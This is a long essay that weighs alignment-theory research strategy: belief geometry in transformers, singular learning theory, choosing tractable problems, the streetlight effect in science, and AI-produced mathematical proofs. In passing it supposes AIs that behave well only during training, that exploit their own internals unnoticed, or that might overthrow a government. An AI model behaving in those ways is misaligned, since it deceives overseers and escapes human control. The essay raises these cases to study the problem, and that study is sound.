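In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues looked for such a shape in a small transformer trained only to predict the next symbol. As *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) recounts, they found it, including its fractal structure, by applying a simple linear map to the network's internal activity. This is unusually good evidence for a theory of neural networks, because the prediction was detailed and nobody had trained the network to represent hidden states.

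Researchers have since tried to bring the theory closer to realistic conditions. *Beliefs in feedback* extends it to agents that interact. Shai and other colleagues reported in 2026 that transformers learn "factored" representations, which track different parts of the world separately. Without something like this, the theory could hardly apply to a complicated world. A single belief about ten independent machines with three states each has to cover 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of states, but separate beliefs about each machine take only 20 numbers in total.

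Natural language is more difficult. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for similar shapes using a tool that splits a network's activity into simpler features. But nobody has a list of the true hidden states behind ordinary text to check the results against. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that the theory specifies what an ideal predictor would track, but does not by itself predict how a network will treat sequences that weren't in its training data.

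Computational mechanics bears most directly on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), because it describes how networks store beliefs, such as whether the diamond in ARC's example is still in the vault. But Shai and colleagues knew the hidden states of the process that generated their data, so they could fit a map from the network's activations to beliefs about those states, whereas ELK is about cases where people can't supply the right answers. Even a perfect account of an AI's beliefs would leave open how to direct its goals.

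The fractal result partly meets Shai's own demand that critics of mainstream alignment research show they can do better, because it came from testing an elegant theory with an experiment that could have failed. Discovering something about a commercial AI model that other interpretability methods had missed would go further toward meeting it.

### Transistors and arithmetic

Benson-Tilsen's main complaint about alignment theory is that it is too slow, but he also thinks that singular learning theory and most work on the insides of networks describe minds at the wrong level. Someone could study arithmetic by examining the transistors in a calculator, but would do far better to study numbers and addition. Similarly, everything an operating system does shows up somewhere in the computer's memory, but someone who wants to understand the system should read the code that manages the memory. He thinks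 describing a mind through its low-level parts strips its thoughts of their meaning.

One researcher answered with a question about heredity. To explain why children's features look like mixtures of their parents' features, should a biologist study noses and eyebrows, genes, or the relation between them? Benson-Tilsen agreed that the discovery of genes was very important, but he thought alignment was more like asking how a body builds its organs. In his view, people need to find structures in a mind that are small enough to understand and design, and that determine what the mind does.

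The researcher also worried that an AI might understand how the low level connects to its own behaviour when people did not, and exploit this without their noticing. Benson-Tilsen replied that people could not stop such an AI even if they understood the low level too, and that they would do better to learn enough about minds to build one that doesn't want to exploit them. Another participant said that researchers in these fields know the problem of levels very well and that many are working on it. Benson-Tilsen did not believe this, because he had talked to many of these researchers and seen what they chose to study.

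His objection is strong against λ on its own, because λ measures how tightly the data constrain a network, and we can't infer the network's goals from that. The objection is weaker against computational mechanics, because a belief about whether a machine is in state A is a belief about the world, described in the terms an observer would use.

Wang and Murfet's method partly avoids the objection, because it tries to influence what a network learns without first working out what its internals mean. Farmers could breed better wheat without knowing about genes because they could recognise good wheat. Similarly, Wang and Murfet could recognise the nesting rule because they understood brackets and had sequences on which it and the alternative rule gave different answers. With an AI that might behave well only during training, recognising the right result is much of the problem, so Benson-Tilsen's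 question about what goals look like inside a mind arises again.

### Selection, bearing and pace

These programmes fit the selection claim better than Kosoy's or Wentworth's do. Murfet said in 2024 that his group had spent three or four years seeing what singular learning theory could reveal about deep learning, and had only more recently turned to alignment. Timaeus's list of its main uncertainties that year included whether the theory was useful in deep learning at all. In both cases, the researchers had a tool and wanted to know what it was good for. They did go on to test it where it could fail, and they accepted Skalse's criticism when they could have defended a more flattering story. They admit that their test problems, brackets and answer style, are convenient ones.

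The original theorems do not address the hard core of alignment, and Skalse was right that they don't even explain ordinary generalisation in neural networks. The newer aim, controlling which of several solutions training finds, is more relevant. Reliable control would supply a step missing from most plans for aiming an AI, though someone would still have to say which solution is right. Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from Timaeus and Britain's AI Security Institute launched in 2026, concedes this. It expects that singular learning theory might supply the "knobs" for influencing an AI but not how to set them, which it hopes to learn from methods such as debate. Control over training would also be of limited use against a sharp left turn if, as Soares fears, an AI gains its most important abilities outside training.

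The pace claim is less damaging to this research than to work on ideal agents. Wang and Murfet's method went from toy transformers to a nine-billion-parameter model in under a year, and it applies to the kind of AI that companies already build. Money is not the immediate obstacle either, as Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* shows. But Resolution thinks superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and it says no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how developers train their largest models. It plans to automate much of the research but is not confident that this will work in time.

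## When is working on the tractable problem the right choice?

Many scientists regard choosing tractable problems as a skill. The mathematician Richard Hamming argued for this in a 1986 talk about how to do great research. Nobody at Bell Labs, where he had worked for 30 years, ever worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success at any of them would have brought a Nobel Prize and a fortune. *The Hamming Question* recounts that he did not consider these problems important, because in his view a problem is important only if somebody has "a reasonable attack" on it.

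By this standard, a researcher who leaves the hard core of alignment alone because nobody knows where to begin is being sensible. But people also quote Hamming against such researchers. In the same talk, he complained that the average scientist spends almost all their time on problems they believe are neither important nor going to lead to important ones. He used to ask the chemists he ate lunch with what the important problems in their field were, and why they weren't working on them. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, later devoted a weekend workshop to his question.

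Both sides can quote him because he wanted a problem to be important and to have a workable approach. He also thought that scientists could create that approach themselves. Claude Shannon, for example, wanted to encode messages in a way that protected them from noise, but did not know how to design such a code. So he asked how well a randomly chosen code would do on average, and proved that the average was as good as anyone could want, which meant that at least one good code had to exist.

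In *How to Solve It* (1945), George Pólya advised students who were stuck on a problem to try a related, easier one first, perhaps by dropping a condition. One of his examples is to draw a square inside a triangle, with two corners on the base and one on each of the other sides. If the fourth corner doesn't have to touch the triangle, there are infinitely many solutions, and their fourth corners all lie on a straight line. The square that solves the original problem has its fourth corner where that line meets the third side. The easier problem helps because the student returns to the dropped condition and uses the easier problem's solutions to satisfy it. Kosoy's theorems about learners that start afresh in every round would be useful in the same way if they helped someone prove a theorem about learners that can make irreversible mistakes.

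In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn explained why choosing tractable problems usually helps science advance. He described most research as puzzle-solving. Scientists who share a paradigm, meaning an accepted body of theory, methods and model solutions, can choose problems that they have good reason to think are soluble, and so they make progress quickly. But he thought that some pressing problems, such as curing cancer or securing a lasting peace, may not be puzzles, because they may have no solution. Scientists, unlike engineers and many doctors, need not choose problems for their urgency, in his view. Alignment researchers are in a worse position, because they have no agreed paradigm that gives them good reason to think a question has an answer, and they may have a deadline.

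### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher can choose between a bold project with a 1% chance of solving the whole alignment problem and a modest one with a 60% chance of solving a hundredth of it. On average, the bold project solves 1% of the problem and the modest one solves 0.6%. If they take equally long, the bold project is the better choice, even though it will almost certainly fail.

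Now suppose the bold project takes ten years and each modest one takes a year, so the researcher could finish ten modest projects in the same time. If each deals with a different hundredth and the results add up, they remove 6.0 points on average. If AI becomes dangerous after five years, the modest projects remove 3.0 points and the unfinished bold project removes none.

But the results may not add up. If ten projects all target the same hundredth of the problem, together they can remove at most that hundredth, even if they all succeed. A partial solution may also be useless, like a bridge that stops short of the far bank, in which case ten modest projects would achieve nothing.

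| Situation | Bold project | Modest projects |
|---|---|---|
| One project of each kind | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Ten years, results add up | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Five years, results add up | 0 | 3.0 |
| Ten years, all the modest projects attempt the same hundredth | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ten years, only a complete solution helps | 1.0 | 0 |
| Five years, only a complete solution helps | 0 | 0 |

If the last row is right, the researcher should try to gain more time instead, which is roughly what MIRI now does.

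A large field can make modest projects worthwhile even when only a complete solution helps. Suppose each modest project tries to solve a hundredth of the problem, takes a year and has a 60% chance of success. A hundred researchers working for ten years could attempt every hundredth ten times, and their chance of solving all of them would be (1 − 0.4¹⁰)¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. If each researcher instead spent the ten years on a different bold project with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and less if the projects tended to fail for the same reason. This is the best argument for letting a field work on whatever it can solve, but it assumes that every piece of the problem is tractable. If even one piece is not, the modest projects can never produce a complete solution. Critics who make the bearing claim think that alignment has an intractable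 piece, which the tractable work leaves out.

Nobody knows how much time there is, and the bold project keeps some of its value as long as ten years are possible. With a 20% chance of having ten years, it is still worth 0.2 points. This is one way to explain why some theorists support bold projects even though they expect very little time. Reed (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. Irving wants to slow AI development now and pursue a much broader mix of theoretical and experimental research. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano says AIs might be able to overthrow a government as early as 2027. Yet his main job is leading the Alignment Research Center's work on a theoretical backup plan, in case today's methods fail completely.

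### When early success narrows a search

Researchers also learn from each other's results, which can change what they choose to work on. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) studies how early information affects people searching for the same thing.

In one of their examples, five people each choose one of five projects in each of two rounds. Each project has a 70% chance of paying 0, a 10% chance of paying 6 and a 20% chance of paying 15. After the first round, everyone learns what the chosen projects pay, and any number of people can share a project without reducing its payoff. If they know nothing at the start, they try all five projects in the first round. They have a 67% chance of finding one that pays 15, and each person earns 14.6 on average over the two rounds.

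Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project yields 6. Anyone who chooses it twice gets 12. Someone who explores alone can expect 3.6 in the first round and 7.8 in the second, a total of 11.4. So nobody explores, and they all do worse than if they had known nothing. This happens without anyone being lazy or irrational, because an explorer bears the whole loss from exploring while everyone shares what the explorer finds.

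The information does harm only when the best projects are neither too rare nor too common. If the chance of a 15 were 2%, with the difference added to the chance of 0, people who explored without the information would average 4.6, so they would be much better off with the known 6. If the chance of a 15 were 30%, with the chance of 0 reduced to match, a lone explorer could expect 13.8 and would explore anyway.

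Hoelzemann and colleagues also ran a similar game online with 180 people, who searched five mountains for topazes, rubies and diamonds. When the experimenters revealed where a ruby was, groups earned about 5% less than groups with no information, and were 56% less likely to find a diamond when there was one. Revealing a topaz, the least valuable gem, had no clear effect.

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in work on genes that cause diseases. In 1982 a study found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which causes extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. Much of the later work followed that lead, and nobody identified the real cause, ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a genetic disease of the colon, found only weak leads. Geneticists searched more widely and had found the cause by 1991, although about as many papers were published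 on Gardner syndrome as on Tangier disease.

Hoelzemann and colleagues found that diseases with a moderately promising gene by 2000 were less likely to have a breakthrough afterwards than those with only weak leads. In the introduction, they report a difference of 16 percentage points and an average delay of 2.8 years across 3,864 diseases. In the detailed results, they report 11 points and 1.7 years across 5,519 diseases.

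Diseases with moderate leads might simply have been harder to solve. The researchers tested this using the fact that genes with a counterpart in laboratory mice are cheaper to study. These genes appear in the literature 2.6 years earlier, partly because they are convenient to study. For some diseases, more of these genes happen to be moderate leads. Those diseases were more likely to have a moderate lead early on, and later had fewer breakthroughs. This is fairly direct evidence that convenience can send a whole field in the wrong direction.

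Alignment theorists should therefore be wary of encouraging results as well as easy problems. A moderate success may keep researchers on a problem they would have left after a complete failure. Kosoy's bandit theorems and Wentworth's natural latents could have this effect, since each is useful, open to extension and well short of its programme's goal. Small fields may be especially exposed. A moderate early lead reduced the chance of a breakthrough by 17 percentage points among the diseases with the fewest researchers, but had no significant effect among those with the most. Alignment theory also has few researchers, and anyone can build on its published theorems.

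The comparison is imperfect, because the players can recognize a ruby and geneticists can test whether a gene matters, but nobody can yet say how much a theorem about learning helps with alignment. The players also choose among unrelated projects, so they learn nothing about where the diamonds are from finding a ruby. Hoelzemann and colleagues checked whether moderate leads for one disease often turned out to be breakthroughs for a related disease, and found only a small effect. Mathematical results, however, often lead to better ones, as when MIRI's attempt to combine two unsatisfying methods led to logical induction. A theorist with good reason to expect a moderate success to lead to a better result should keep working on it.

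The study also uses "streetlight" in a milder sense than Wentworth does, because the ruby under its light is worth having, whereas the drunk's keys are not under the light at all. So the evidence supports a version of the selection claim but has little to do with the bearing claim.

### Defences from within alignment

One reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability", but accepted that streetlighting is sometimes a problem. In the invented example, the reviewer's argument holds if small results add up, but not if only a complete solution helps.

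David Manheim, who co-wrote the earlier survey of arguments for MIRI's research, has defended mathematical safety work partly by pointing to who is available to do it. He argued that work on making language models safe was not short of money, and that people who were good at the mathematics were not equally suited to machine-learning experiments. So a mathematician who works on theory takes little away from other work. He also thought that ordinary methods and regulation would not be enough for much more capable AIs, but might keep roughly human-level ones under control for a decade, or optimistically two. Theorists could use that time. But that is a long time compared with Irving's forecast, and Manheim thought such research was unlikely to lead directly to safety within a few years.

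The argument about skills is sound, but it shows only that the mathematician gives up little by doing mathematics. Someone still has to show that the mathematics helps. The neighbour who owned only a battery tester gave up nothing by testing the battery, but she helped only because the battery happened to be flat.

Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, is more suspicious of personal fit. In *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis*, Ruthenis warns that people who choose work because it suits them may choose something irrelevant and have no impact. Research can be too concrete for its findings to carry over to much more capable AIs in time. An extreme example is compiling a giant table of one model's answers to different prompts. Research can also be too abstract to connect with practice in time, like trying to solve alignment by first asking why anything exists. Ruthenis thinks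 that with unlimited time, almost any starting point would eventually lead to a solution. For example, someone who studied one model exhaustively would get bored, move on to others and begin to notice what the models had in common.

Ruthenis recommends the narrowest project that would still be enough to solve alignment. This rule keeps people from choosing a project only because it is easy, but it helps only those who know what would be enough. Ruthenis is working on a theory of how an AI's model of the world is organised. Someone who thinks language models only need to get bigger would call this out of touch, while someone who thinks alignment requires much more control over an AI's design would call it playing with toys. Two people can therefore apply the same rule and each conclude that the other is streetlighting.

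A commenter objected to the goal of solving alignment as quickly as possible, arguing that the solution has to work for the first very capable AI built, and that a solution for a design nobody is building contributes nothing. Another replied that companies might switch to a design that someone could demonstrably align. The first commenter doubted that many would if the safer design seemed certain to lose the race. The objection is much more serious for Kosoy's programme than for singular learning theory, which researchers already apply to ordinary networks.

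The reviewer of Wentworth's essay who favoured curiosity rejects working backwards from the goal. The reviewer thinks it is somewhat counterproductive even to treat alignment as a field that exists to solve one big problem, when it could aim for deep scientific understanding. This view has some merit, because people who plan backwards from a solution need to know roughly what it looks like, and in a confused field they may plan for the wrong one. But researchers normally develop the good taste that the reviewer requires by finding out which past choices worked, and alignment theorists have had few chances to do that.

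### When proofs become cheap

In the second half of 2026, AI greatly increased the amount of mathematics that can be done. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the 4,000 open problems it had given an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes leading AIs as superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

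AI that can prove theorems weakens one reason for choosing easy problems, because a theorist can now attempt a much harder theorem for the same effort. Most problems that people can state precisely are now tractable, but many of the questions closest to the hard core of alignment have no precise statement for the AI to prove.

In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 thread where mathematicians and alignment researchers discussed what mathematicians should do next, one commenter thought that many problems in agent foundations were either ill-defined or intractable. For example, nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, which is the difficulty behind the problem of the $5 and $10 bills. Someone has to do the philosophical work of deciding what properties an answer should have before an AI can prove that anything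 has them. The commenter wanted formal versions of these problems that were tractable without losing all their relevance to AI, and a working mathematician agreed.

If AI speeds up proofs but not the search for the right question, the gain depends on how much of a theorist's time the search takes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 10 spent finding the question and 90 spent proving things about it. If AI makes the proving a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days, so the theorist works about nine times as fast. If finding the question takes 50 of the 100 days, the project takes 50.5 days, and the theorist works only about twice as fast. Kosoy's work on bandits resembles the first case, and her attempt to define what a user values probably resembles the second.

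Mechanical checking has a similar limit. Of OpenAI's results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The computer confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to decide whether the formal statement captures the original question. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed this for these results. People can check the formal statement of a famous conjecture against one that mathematicians have used for decades, but they have no agreed version of "this AI pursues its user's goals".

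Easier proofs could even make streetlighting worse. A mathematician in the thread had just released more than 100 pages of open problems in AI safety, written by Claude and GPT and organised into eight research agendas, to attract other mathematicians. The list may well bring in useful people. But if AIs both pose the problems and prove the theorems, the field could produce results much faster than anyone can judge their importance. Benson-Tilsen replied that he did not think anyone could feasibly point newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter.

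The value of an AI's proof also depends on what the proof is for. After an earlier OpenAI result, 28 Fields medallists signed an open letter warning that AI companies' use of open problems as tests might close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). In Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz says she needed another AI's help to read the AI's proof of a conjecture she had worked on for much of her career. Kosoy could still use such a proof, because a guarantee about an AI holds whether or not anyone finds the proof enlightening. It would be less useful to Soares, who valued theory because it might make people less confused about minds.

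Moshkovitz also thought mathematics could become "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could help check and carry out. Alignment theorists could use AI to test whether they are working on the right problems. Until now, Soares's test of whether a plan would help if it succeeded was mostly a thought experiment, but a theorist could now give an AI the theorems a programme hopes for and see whether the ones it proves bring anyone closer to directing an AI's goals. Within hours, an AI might also find a mistake like the one in Kosoy's conjecture about inferring values, before other people built on the conjecture.

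Building a career on theorems that don't matter may also become harder. If anyone can buy a theorem for a few hundred dollars, funders have less reason to be impressed by one and may ask why it was worth proving. But they may simply expect more theorems.

Theorists disagree about how much AI will help their research. Resolution argues that it is time to automate alignment research because the best AIs can now make "nontrivial theoretical progress". It also thinks that theory offers more ways to check whether an answer is right than experiments that only try to improve a score. The announcement *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* is more cautious. The team plans to study concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory, for reasons that mostly go back to *Embedded Agency*, and it joined Resolution partly to speed up its research with AI. The announcement is unsure how much this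 will help and considers the work unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. Partly for that reason, it generally gives delaying superintelligence a higher priority than technical safety research.
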